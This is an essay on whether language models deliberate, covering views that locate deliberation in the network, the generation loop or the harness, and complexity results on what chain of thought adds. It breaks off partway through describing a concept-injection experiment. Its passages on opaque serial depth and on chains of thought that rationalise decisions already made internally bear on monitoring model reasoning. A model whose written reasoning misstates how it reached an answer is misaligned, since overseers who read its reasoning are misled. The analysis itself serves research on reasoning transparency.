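# Deliberation in language models as a property of the whole loop of network, context and sampler

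## What it means to deliberate, and the parts of a running language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all run on such models. Since OpenAI released its o1 system in 2024, many of these models write out intermediate working, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It can run for pages and may include a proposed method, a fault found in it and a second attempt. Writing it out often improves the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment from 2022 in which a model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 16% to 47% when Wei and colleagues prompted it to write out its steps.

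When people say that a model deliberates by writing out its reasoning before it answers, they may mean different things by "the model". They may mean the trained network, the network together with the text it is producing and the procedure that picks each word, or a whole product with its tools and files. Which of these deliberates, if any of them does, depends partly on how the machinery works and partly on what deliberation is.

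### One step of generation

Suppose a user asks a language model to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far is the *context*. The *network*, meaning the trained weights and the fixed computation they define, takes in the context and computes a probability for every token that might come next. One such run is a *pass*. A separate procedure, the *sampler*, then uses these probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the end of the context. The network then runs again on the longer context.

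The cycle stops when the sampler picks a special end token or the context reaches its maximum length. The network, the sampler and the growing context together make up the *loop*. Within a single pass, later layers of the network send nothing back to earlier ones, as *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) points out. Their results can reach earlier layers only through the loop, on a later pass.

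Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, write the cycle as a formula. Let $s_1 \dots s_n$ be the tokens of the starting text and $s_{n+1} \dots s_{n+k}$ the tokens of the continuation. Then

$$p(s_{n+1} \dots s_{n+k} \mid s_1 \dots s_n) = p(s_{n+1} \mid s_1 \dots s_n)\, p(s_{n+2} \mid s_1 \dots s_{n+1}) \cdots p(s_{n+k} \mid s_1 \dots s_{n+k-1}).$$

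Each factor on the right comes from one pass. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over strings. Here it also describes a procedure, because the sampler fixes $s_{n+1}$ before the network computes anything about $s_{n+2}$, and the second computation takes the chosen token as given. If the sampler picks "13" instead of "10", every later pass starts from a text with "13" in it.

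*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) lists the usual kinds of sampler. A greedy sampler always takes the most probable token. Others draw at random, sometimes after sharpening or flattening the probabilities (the "temperature" setting) or discarding all but the most probable tokens. The formula fits only a sampler that draws from the network's probabilities unchanged, since the other kinds alter each factor. With a greedy sampler the loop involves no chance, so if a loop can deliberate, it can do so without randomness. Lewandowski and colleagues ran their models with greedy samplers to make the output deterministic.

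Most products wrap further code around the loop. Van Duijn and colleagues call this code the *harness*. It builds prompts, calls tools, keeps records and feeds results back in, and it may call the same network many times in different roles. They illustrate a technique called tree of thoughts with the puzzle about 24. An ordinary program prompts the model to propose first moves, such as 10 − 4 = 6. In a separate call, it prompts the model to judge how promising each resulting position is. The program itself stores the tree of positions and backtracks from dead ends until a branch reaches (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

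### Reactive and deliberative mechanisms

In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996), Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, separated reactive mechanisms from deliberative ones. In a purely reactive system, every response happens as soon as its triggering condition holds, unless another reaction blocks it. Sloman suggests that insects may be like this, and perhaps also deer, whose young can run with the herd soon after birth. Such a system can be intricate, improve with training and settle conflicts between competing responses, but it cannot construct representations of several possible actions, evaluate them and choose between them before performing any of them.

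An animal needs that further ability in new situations, where its ready-made responses run out and it has to combine actions in new ways. With N kinds of component and K choices to make, the number of combinations is on the order of N^K, so ten kinds of step and six choices already give a million. Trying them out in the world would be slow and quite possibly fatal, so it is better to search hypothetically, using an internal model. For that, Sloman argues, the system needs a memory in which it can build temporary structures and hold several rival plans for comparison before it selects one. Sloman calls this the "core difference" between deliberative and purely reactive systems. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) calls the ability "what if" reasoning, which considers possible futures and forms plans. Sloman's third layer, meta-management, monitors the other two and to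 some extent redirects them.

Sloman says explicitly that the processes that create, compare and select plans in a deliberative mechanism may themselves be reactive, provided they work on internal structures and not directly on the environment. Showing that each of a system's components only reacts is therefore not enough to show that the system does not deliberate.

Deliberation should not be defined too loosely, though. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, complains that researchers use "deliberative" for quite different things. Some apply it to any component that evaluates two options and selects one, including a neural network that selects the option with the strongest activation. Sloman calls that "proto-deliberative" and reserves "deliberative" for mechanisms that compare alternative courses of several steps, in a notation where the meaning of a whole expression depends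 on the meanings of its parts, as it does in a sentence. By this standard a greedy sampler is proto-deliberative at best, since it only finds the largest number in a list. Sloman also warns that a suitably trained reactive system can produce the same outward behaviour as a deliberative one, which is relevant to language models because their behaviour alone may not show which kind of system they are.

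Following these distinctions, a working definition of deliberation is representing possibilities that are not actual, comparing them, and letting the comparison determine what one does or concludes. The definition includes conclusions because language models mostly answer questions rather than act. It does not require consciousness, a concept that Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, considered too muddled to serve as a requirement in AI research. It does not require good judgment either, since someone who weighs two bad plans and picks the worse one has still deliberated. It also leaves open what gives a representation its meaning, a question that critics of machine deliberation emphasize.

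Whether language models deliberate depends largely on how deliberation is defined. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, makes a similar point about reasoning. Whether language models truly reason depends on what true reasoning is, and the answer changes if one regards reasoning purely as a functional process. The working definition of deliberation is functional in this sense. A critic who thinks deliberation requires more than function will reject the definition, and no experiment on language models will settle that disagreement.

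### The puzzle

A single pass by itself looks like a reaction. The network turns the present text into probabilities by the same fixed computation each time, and that computation can work out only so much in one pass. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the language model as a memory-less function from a prompt to an answer, which retains nothing between calls, so anything it is to take into account must be in the prompt.

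Over a long series of passes, a model can consider options and reject them. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing. When asked to rewrite a sentence, it rejected one phrase for adding the idea of "deep-seated", which was not in the original, and another because "that's not a word". It then noted that "cast" can be less forceful than "flung", and settled on "hurled". DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built from the same base, offered suggestions on the same task with hardly any such revision.

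The contrast holds well beyond one sentence. Kim and colleagues collected chains of thought on 8,262 problems and had another language model mark them for conversational behaviour. On the same problems, and after controlling for text length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift to another perspective. For a second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, the gaps over its ordinary counterpart were 46 and 38 points. Such behaviour was also more common on harder problems. These measurements cover only the text, which can read like a debate even if the debate has no influence on the answer. Still, listing options, objecting to them and changing course closely match the working definition.

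So each pass responds only to the text in its context, but that text includes earlier proposals and objections. In the puzzle about 24, a chain of thought might try 13 + 10 = 23, find that 4 and 9 cannot turn 23 into 24, and go back to look for a different first step, without any single pass having to do all of that.

### Four answers

On the *network view*, the trained network deliberates, and the written text records or assists the deliberation. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to predict whether a model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activity along the direction the probe had found, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and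 the chain of thought often rationalised the new decision. These results are evidence against the idea that models always decide through writing. They support the network view less than they may seem to, because that view requires the network to compare options internally, and an early decision might instead be a reflex.

On the *loop view*, deliberation is a property of the whole cycle of network, sampler and growing context. The philosopher David Chalmers comes close to this view in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he says that models using a chain of thought are doing something at least analogous to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. Lewandowski and colleagues treat the sequence of text as the model's memory, like the paper a person uses for a long calculation. This makes the context an obvious candidate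 for the memory for temporary structures that Sloman requires.

Others would count the harness, as well as the loop, as part of what deliberates. In tree of thoughts, an ordinary program stores the rival positions and does the backtracking, so it would be odd to leave it out when asking what compared the options. Van Duijn and colleagues say it is debatable whether the language model or the harness does the "self-reflecting" in such systems. They also note that a capacity missing from the bare model may appear in the larger system, and connect this with philosophers' arguments that notebooks can be parts of a mind. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating language model agents as normal agents, rejects the whole approach. It argues that memory scaffolding gives an agent no mental states, and that observers infer what looks like a state of mind from the accumulated trace of its outputs.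 It adds that a single contradictory token can ruin an entire plan. The fragility is real, but it seems to be a reason for thinking that these systems deliberate badly rather than not at all. The trace is also more than evidence for observers, because the network takes it as input on the next pass.

The remaining answer is that nothing in the system deliberates. Keshet holds that drawing a token from a learned distribution is not choosing, and that reasoning models change nothing essential, since the same mechanism generates their intermediate steps. When such a system selects among several candidate solutions, in Keshet's view, it goes by likelihood, consistency or an external score and does not recognise reasons as reasons. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating the language model as a Markov kernel, a fixed rule that assigns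 to each context a distribution over next tokens. Generation applies this rule repeatedly, and on this account what people call reasoning consists of regularities in the rule, learned from data, with no guarantee of logical consistency. Højer prefers to call it "inference".

The appeal to a single repeated mechanism is not very persuasive. Every computer program runs by repeating a few fixed operations, including programs that search through chess moves, and Sloman had already allowed for deliberation built from reactive parts. In Højer's own formalism, the state of the process is the recent text, so a proposal written fifty tokens ago stays in the state as long as it fits in the context. Keshet's point about reasons is stronger. It relies on a distinction between states that mean something to the system itself and states that, like a thermometer's reading, mean something only to outside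 interpreters. If deliberation requires states of the first kind, a system can list and compare options without deliberating. The two sides disagree about this requirement, which the working definition does not include.

### What the loop view claims

The loop view holds that when a language model sets out alternatives in a chain of thought, compares them over a series of steps, and the comparison determines its answer, the repeating cycle of network, sampler and context deliberates, not the network alone. This is a claim about *constitution*, that the text and the sampler are parts of the process and not merely outside causes or aids. The view has no canonical defence under this name. It combines claims from writers who may well reject the combined view.

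The claim is also conditional. A model has not deliberated through the loop if it answers "Paris" in one token when asked for the capital of France, or if its answer was already fixed before it wrote three paragraphs of reasoning that had no effect on it. Experiments are needed to determine how often real chains of thought meet the condition.

The loop view implies nothing about whether a model understands its own words, can suffer or deserves moral consideration. Keshet ties deliberation so closely to commitment and moral responsibility that accepting that a machine deliberates would go a long way towards accepting that it has these too. The loop view separates them, and someone could accept everything Keshet says about responsibility and still hold that the loop compares options. The loop view also differs from the thesis Chalmers defends in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*,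 that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. His thesis concerns the identity of the conversational partner, and a single thread might contain dozens of deliberations or none.

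## What one pass of the network can compute, and what repetition adds

### Why a pass has a fixed depth

Today's language models use transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer turns each token of the context into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through the layers in order. Each layer first combines each vector with information from other vectors, an operation called *attention*, and then transforms the result. After the final layer, the last token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

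A longer context gives every layer more positions to work on, but it does not add layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, treat the number of layers as a constant and do not count input length among the network's parameters, since the same network can read texts of any length. A network with 80 layers applies all 80 to both a ten-word question and a long report. Each layer can process all positions at the same time, so the report gets far more computation in total but no more of it in sequence. The number of steps that must happen one after another is the *serial depth*, and the architecture fixes it for a single pass.

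Complexity theorists have long studied the same restriction in circuits. A circuit is a diagram of logic gates in which signals flow only forward, from the input bits to an output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through them. The class *TC0* contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is a simple kind of threshold gate, which checks whether the number of 1s among its inputs reaches a set level.

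Any problem a transformer can decide in a single pass lies in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal showed this in earlier work and start from it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). TC0 circuits can still multiply and divide long binary numbers and add up a long list of them, because the work splits into parts that can run in parallel. The restriction matters for problems where each step seems to need the result of the previous one.

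### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and someone swaps them in pairs.

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

Anyone who writes down every row needs only the latest row and the next swap to work out the following row. To get from BCADE to ECADB, one exchanges the first and last letters and copies the rest. The same is true of a language model that writes out the rows. Each pass has to find the latest row, find the next swap and produce one letter, which takes no more layers for the thousandth swap than for the first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth to zero. The output of one pass through the layers becomes an input token, and the next pass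 can use all the layers to process it.

Without written rows, a single pass has to process the whole list of swaps. Two consecutive swaps amount to one rearrangement, which can be worked out without knowing where any cup is. A circuit can therefore combine the swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so a network with dozens of layers could in principle follow quite a long shuffle in one pass. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed, so for any given network some lists are too long for this method.

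Nobody knows whether a cleverer method could keep the depth constant. The best reason to doubt it is a theorem that Li and colleagues use. Barrington proved in 1986 that composing rearrangements of five elements is as hard as any problem in *NC1*, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with polynomially many gates of at most two inputs each. Lists of swaps are no easier, since at most four swaps produce any rearrangement of five cups. If circuits of constant depth could follow the cups through lists of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, and many problems that seem to need growing depth would not need it. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

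### Training networks with and without written steps

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training transformers from scratch to compose sequences of rearrangements of five elements. Some networks learned to give the final answer directly, while others learned to write the arrangement after every step. Training on intermediate arrangements also gives a network more information about the task, so the researchers added a "hint" condition to control for this. Networks in this condition trained on the same intermediate arrangements but had to predict each one from the input alone, without reading the ones before it.

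Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Only the networks that wrote out their steps solved the task well, even though Li and colleagues required every token of the chain to be right. The hints had supplied the same information during training, so the advantage came from being able to read back earlier results.

The other tasks fit this explanation. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7 is in TC0, and shallow networks with hints did this well at moderate lengths, although written steps still helped on long sequences. Repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a prime probably has no parallel shortcut. Networks had difficulty learning it without written steps, but a single layer was enough with them. Each network was trained on one artificial task, with written steps that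 the researchers had designed. The results confirm that written steps can supply missing depth, but not that a commercial model's chain of thought usually does so.

### How much power the written steps add

The benefit of repetition depends on how many tokens the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out which problems a transformer can solve when that number grows at different rates with the input length, *n*.

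| Written steps | With n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Only problems in L, which need memory for just a fixed number of counters |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | All regular languages, and some further problems |
| Any polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

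A regular language is a problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. Tracking the order of five cups as they are swapped is one example, because there are only 120 possible orders, and writing one row per swap is enough to solve it. A harder problem is deciding whether a set of one-way roads leads from one town to another. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a quadratic number of steps is enough for this, but a single pass probably cannot do it on maps of every size.

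Very short chains hardly help, and Li and colleagues explain why. If a model writes ten tokens and each can be only 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written. When the length of the chain grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, the number of possible chains stays polynomial, so the circuit stays within TC0. In principle, then, more parallel work could replace a short chain. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

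The proof for longer chains treats the loop as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a fixed control unit reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network plays the part of the control unit and the context keeps the record of the tape, with one new token for each step of the machine. This works only if the network can find what the machine last wrote at a particular place, which may be thousands of tokens back. There is a technical obstacle, because attention computes averages. A count *q* turns up as *q/i* at position *i* and as *q/j* at position *j*, so equal counts look different. Merrill and Sabharwal get round this with a function that they call the layer-norm hash:

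$$\phi(x, y) = \mathrm{layer\_norm}(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y).$$

Here layer normalisation, which transformers already contain, rescales the four numbers to a vector of length 1. This cancels the division, so $\phi(q/i, 1/i) = \phi(q, 1)$ at every position. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when their counts are equal, so attention can pick out the matching entry. This lookup lets the context serve as working memory in these proofs.

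Li and colleagues use a different construction with the same division of labour. Their transformer evaluates a circuit one gate per written token. At each step, attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the text, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's value, which becomes the next token. They note that this explains why Wei and colleagues had earlier found no improvement over answering directly when they prompted a model to write a row of dots instead of its reasoning. The dots take up as many passes as real steps but carry no intermediate values.

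For chains of any given length, Merrill and Sabharwal place the loop between two bounds. Write TIME(*r*) for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *r* steps, and CoT(*r*) for those that a transformer can solve with about *r* written tokens. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors in the upper bound,

$$\mathrm{TIME}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(r^2 + n^2).$$

The left half restates the simulation, in which one token carries out one machine step. The right half comes from counting operations. Each new token can draw on all the tokens before it, so the computation in a pass grows with the length of the context, and the computation needed to produce a text of *n* + *r* tokens grows with the square of that length. A chain of thought is therefore at least as powerful as an ordinary computation of the same length, and at most about quadratically more powerful.

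### Longer chains always add something

These bounds leave open whether the benefit ever stops. Perhaps a chain of *n* tokens can already do whatever a chain of *n*² tokens can. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved in November 2026 that it cannot. For every reasonable function *r* with $r(n) \ge n$, and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r^{1+\varepsilon}).$$

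The symbol means that the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left and something more. Even raising the length from *n* to $n^{1.01}$ makes new problems solvable.

A rough version follows from the bounds above and the time hierarchy theorem. Hartmanis and Stearns proved this theorem in 1965, showing that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Each conversion between transformers and Turing machines makes the bounds much looser, so this argument separates chains of length *r* only from chains of length $r^9$. To close the gap, Le and colleagues use padding, an old technique of lengthening an input with meaningless symbols.

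Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that *n* written steps were always as good as *n*². Take a problem that needs *n*³ steps, which is a million steps for an input of 100 tokens. Now add 1,000 stars to the end of the input, making it about 1,100 tokens long. The problem needs only a quadratic number of steps relative to this padded input, because a million is less than 1,100². By the supposition, about 1,100 steps are then enough. But a transformer can write the stars itself at the start of its chain of thought and continue as if they had been part of the input. It can therefore solve the original problem in two or three thousand steps, well under 100² = 10,000. So if *n* steps were as good as *n*², then *n*² would be as good as *n*³. Repeating the argument extends this to *n*⁴ and eventually to *n*⁹, which contradicts the rough version.

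The proof is difficult mainly because attention would normally take in the stars along with the real input, which would change the result. Le and colleagues build the transformer so that the stars do not affect the result. Padding does not work for chains shorter than the input, so the theorem does not cover a model that reads a long document and writes one paragraph of reasoning about it.

### What the results assume

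All these theorems describe idealised transformers. The upper bounds limit the numbers inside the network to a precision in bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to represent a position in the text. The constructions that simulate Turing machines use "saturated" attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions and gives the rest none. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, although Kolaitis and Sengupta report that it can imitate most of the sharper kinds. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that layer normalisation is slightly modified and that each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. Their sampler is deterministic, with the network mapping each text to one next token.

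The theorems also assume that the context can grow without limit, whereas every real model has a maximum, so strictly speaking they imply nothing about what any single model can do on inputs of bounded size. They describe how the computation a problem requires grows with the size of the input, and which designs can provide it.

The claim that no single pass can follow five cups through lists of every length also depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 differs from NC1. The status of that assumption was worth checking in late 2026, because AI systems had just settled several famous questions in complexity theory. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports proofs of the unique games conjecture and of the claim that randomness adds nothing to computation with logarithmic memory. Three weeks later, an AI system refuted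 the exponential time hypothesis, on which researchers had based many other results, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the same blog. A proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, followed in November. According to the blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

None of these results decides whether TC0 equals NC1. The closest progress concerns *AC0*, the weaker class of constant-depth circuits without majority gates. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) builds on an OpenAI paper that broke a four-decade barrier for depth-three circuits. Much less is known about circuits with majority gates. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), from June, calls it a central open problem to show that some explicit function needs more than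 polynomially many gates in TC0, and adds that strong bounds are missing even at depth three. In early December, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are still no good approaches to P versus NP. That is a separate question, but it is hard for a similar reason, since one has to show that every efficient method fails. The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ still appears to be open and remains plausible, but the exponential time hypothesis was also a standard assumption until October.

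The more general claim, that the loop can solve problems no single pass can, does not depend on any unproved assumption. By the upper bound, a Turing machine can imitate a single pass of a fixed transformer in about *n*² steps. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in *n*³ steps but not in about *n*², so no single pass can solve them. By the lower bound, a transformer can solve them by writing *n*³ tokens. This argument relies on the total amount of work, however, and does not address its order. The cups are interesting because following them takes very little work, and the only apparent obstacle is that the work has to happen in sequence.

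Li and colleagues also prove one unconditional result about sequential computation. When the network's numbers have a fixed number of bits and it rounds after every addition, as real hardware does, a single pass falls within AC0. AC0 circuits provably cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, or compose sequences of rearrangements of five elements at every length. A transformer with the same low precision can compose them if it writes out a number of steps that grows linearly with the input. The stronger assumption is therefore needed only if the network's precision grows with the text.

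### From computing power to deliberation

A long chain uses the same weights as a single pass, so its extra power must come from elsewhere. Running the network a thousand times on an unchanged context would produce the same probabilities each time, so a defender of the network view can't attribute that power to repetition alone. Each run has to leave something for the next to use. Transformers do keep some internal results from earlier passes, but in the standard design these feed only into higher layers. The sampled token carries a finished result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The extra power therefore belongs to the network together with the sampler and the growing text, much as a Turing machine's power belongs to its control unit together with its tape. This fact about computation leaves the philosophical question of constitution open.

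The theorems also concern what some choice of weights can express, not whether training will find those weights or whether a trained model will use its chain as the constructions do. Lewandowski and colleagues found that even networks with random, untrained weights can support universal computation in a loop, so this kind of computing power is not enough by itself to distinguish a system that reasons from one that does not.

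Following the cups is not an example of deliberation either, because each row has exactly one correct successor and the model has no alternatives to compare. Conversely, some comparisons need hardly any serial depth. A single pass can score twenty options in parallel and find the highest score, so the theorems do not rule out that a network weighs simple options internally before it writes a word. They are a stronger objection to the network view when the options are plans of many steps, which is what Sloman requires for deliberation proper. To judge such a plan, a system has to work out what each step would do to the situation that the earlier steps would have produced. That is often a problem like following the cups, and a system comparing two plans has to solve one for each plan.

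## What is carried from one step to the next

If a plan has too many steps for one pass, the system has to carry partial results over to later passes. A pass of a standard language model leaves behind the token that the sampler picks and the *key-value cache*, a store of vectors that the network computed on the way to its output. The cache is many thousands of times larger than the token, but only the token lets a chain of reasoning have more steps than the network has layers.

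### The token and the cache

Each layer of the network computes query, key and value vectors for every token in the text. Attention compares the newest token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, converts the matches into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values. In the puzzle about 24, a pass used to find a new first step can therefore use what the network computed for the tokens in "13 + 10 = 23".

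Keys and values never change once the network has computed them, because no token attends to later ones. Software therefore keeps them in memory instead of computing them again on every pass. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, work out the cost for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. It has 34 layers, and each layer stores four keys and four values per token. Each of these vectors has 256 numbers of two bytes, which gives

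$$34 \times (4 + 4) \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes}$$

per token, or about 1.1 million bits. The token carries far less. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, and usually less, since the network tends to favour a few candidates. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens therefore conveys about two kilobytes at most, while a cache of Gemma's kind takes up 139 megabytes for the same text.

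### Why only the token restarts the stack

Attention in layer 50 uses keys and values that layer 50 computed from the output of layer 49 at earlier tokens. It has no access to the output of layer 50 or any higher layer at those tokens. Results in the cache can therefore move forward along the text and up through the layers, but never down. If each computation in a chain depends on the one before, the chain must move up a layer each time, so a network with 80 layers limits it to 80 computations, however long the text is.

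The sampled token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. When an 80-layer network generates 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain of computation is therefore 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 layers. If a person had typed the same 1,000 tokens and the network only read them, the longest chain would be 80 layers.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) replace the layer, a loose unit, with elementary operations in a circuit that computes the same function as the network. Their *opaque serial depth* is the longest run of such operations between two points that people can read, such as two written tokens. For Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, they found upper bounds on this depth from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

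Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(17 + \log_2 S + 4\log_2 d),$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *S* the length of the text and *d* the length of the vectors, and each logarithm is rounded up to a whole number. The logarithms appear because a circuit can add numbers in pairs, just as it can combine swaps of the cups. With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 1,000 tokens, the depth is 80 × (17 + 10 + 52) = 6,320. With a text of a million tokens it is 7,120. Making the text a thousand times longer deepens a pass by only about 13%.

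The restriction visibly affects how models handle ordinary language. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. The model gave advice on footwear for a river bank. When asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it said this was highly likely. Earlier work by Lepori and colleagues on another model had found that "bank" was still ambiguous in the lower layers and took on the river meaning only in higher ones. When the network processes later words, its lower layers cannot use the meaning it settled on higher up. They could have used it if the model had written "river bank". Mozer and colleagues consider writing out such small inferences a "cop out", since people make them without spelling them out. They would prefer networks that pass information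 from higher layers to lower ones internally.

Several existing designs do something like this. The table shows the analyses by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and by Sheffield and colleagues applied to an 80-layer network that generates 1,000 tokens.

| Design | Longest chain that avoids written tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 80 layers |
| Looped transformer that runs its stack four times per token | 320 layers |
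| Recurrent layers, which update an internal state at every token | About 1,080 steps |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds the final vector back in place of a token | 80,000 layers |

Some recurrent layers in current use have parallel shortcuts, so they add much less depth than the table suggests. Sheffield and colleagues also describe a looped design in which layers at different depths share one cache. A lower layer could then read what a higher layer had stored, so the cache alone would support a chain that grows with the text.

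The difference between 80 and 80,000 therefore holds for standard transformers but not for every possible language model. It probably still holds roughly for the leading models. Developers keep the exact designs secret, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

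### The text as the state of the process

The state of a process is whatever one needs to know about it now to continue it. For a standard language model, the text so far is enough if one also has the weights and the sampler's settings. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board before each reset. Any result the person uses from an earlier interval must have been carried by the board.

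The cache also survives from one pass to the next, but it contains only what the network would compute again from the same text. An operator could stop a model halfway through a chain of thought, delete the cache, copy the text to another machine with the same weights, and continue. *notes on transformer consciousness*, a speculative forum post, points out that the network does the same computation at each position whether it is generating a text or reading it back. This is true whether or not the post's inferences about experience are correct. A random sampler changes little, because the text already records the results of all past draws.

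Qasim and colleagues tested whether the cache is dispensable. They had six models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, generate 30 tokens with the cache and then without it, reprocessing the whole text on every pass. Every model produced the same 30 tokens both times, but generation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

Rounding can make a model produce different text with the cache than without it. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems for up to 128 tokens, and the texts with and without the cache differed every time, even with a greedy sampler. The two methods add numbers in different orders, and in 16-bit arithmetic (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When Chodavarapu and Xu switched to 32-bit arithmetic, both methods produced the same tokens.

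The two results are compatible. The proof by Qasim and colleagues assumes that both methods carry out their operations in the same order, and a run of 30 tokens gives a tiny error few chances to change a close choice between tokens. In exact arithmetic, the text and weights determine the cache completely, and on real hardware they determine it up to rounding. Chodavarapu and Xu also found that runs with the cache were more accurate in eight of nine conditions, which one would not expect if the errors were pure noise. They take this as a sign that the divergence is systematic. It doesn't suggest that the cache holds extra knowledge about the problem, because more precise arithmetic removes the effect.

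Even though the text is sufficient, one pass may not get everything out of it. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, describes a coding agent that has seen every edit to a file but never the finished file. The edits may determine the file's contents, but working those out can take about as many sequential steps as there were edits. Keiblinger also trained small networks to track a position in a maze while withholding the outcome of some moves, so a network had to infer whether it had hit a wall. With 64 outcomes withheld, a one-layer transformer was right 46% of the time and a four-layer transformer 83%. A single-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that updates an internal state after every input, reached 94%. A chain of thought can make up for the missing depth here only if it records the current position and not just the moves.

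Models can also fail to use what they have written. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer their guesses with "higher" or "lower". In its fast mode, it said the number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and then higher than 70. In its thinking mode, it wrote in its reasoning that it had chosen 42, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

### Is the thinking in the cache?

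One objection to the loop view comes from the difference in size between the two channels. If 1,000 tokens of reasoning take up two kilobytes as text and 139 megabytes as cache, perhaps the cache holds the thinking and the text records only a little of it.

An experiment by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, lends this some support. They gave a model with 32 billion parameters a short scripted conversation. While the model processed the first exchange, they added a vector for a concept, such as death or programming, to its middle layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the model's answers could come only from the cache.

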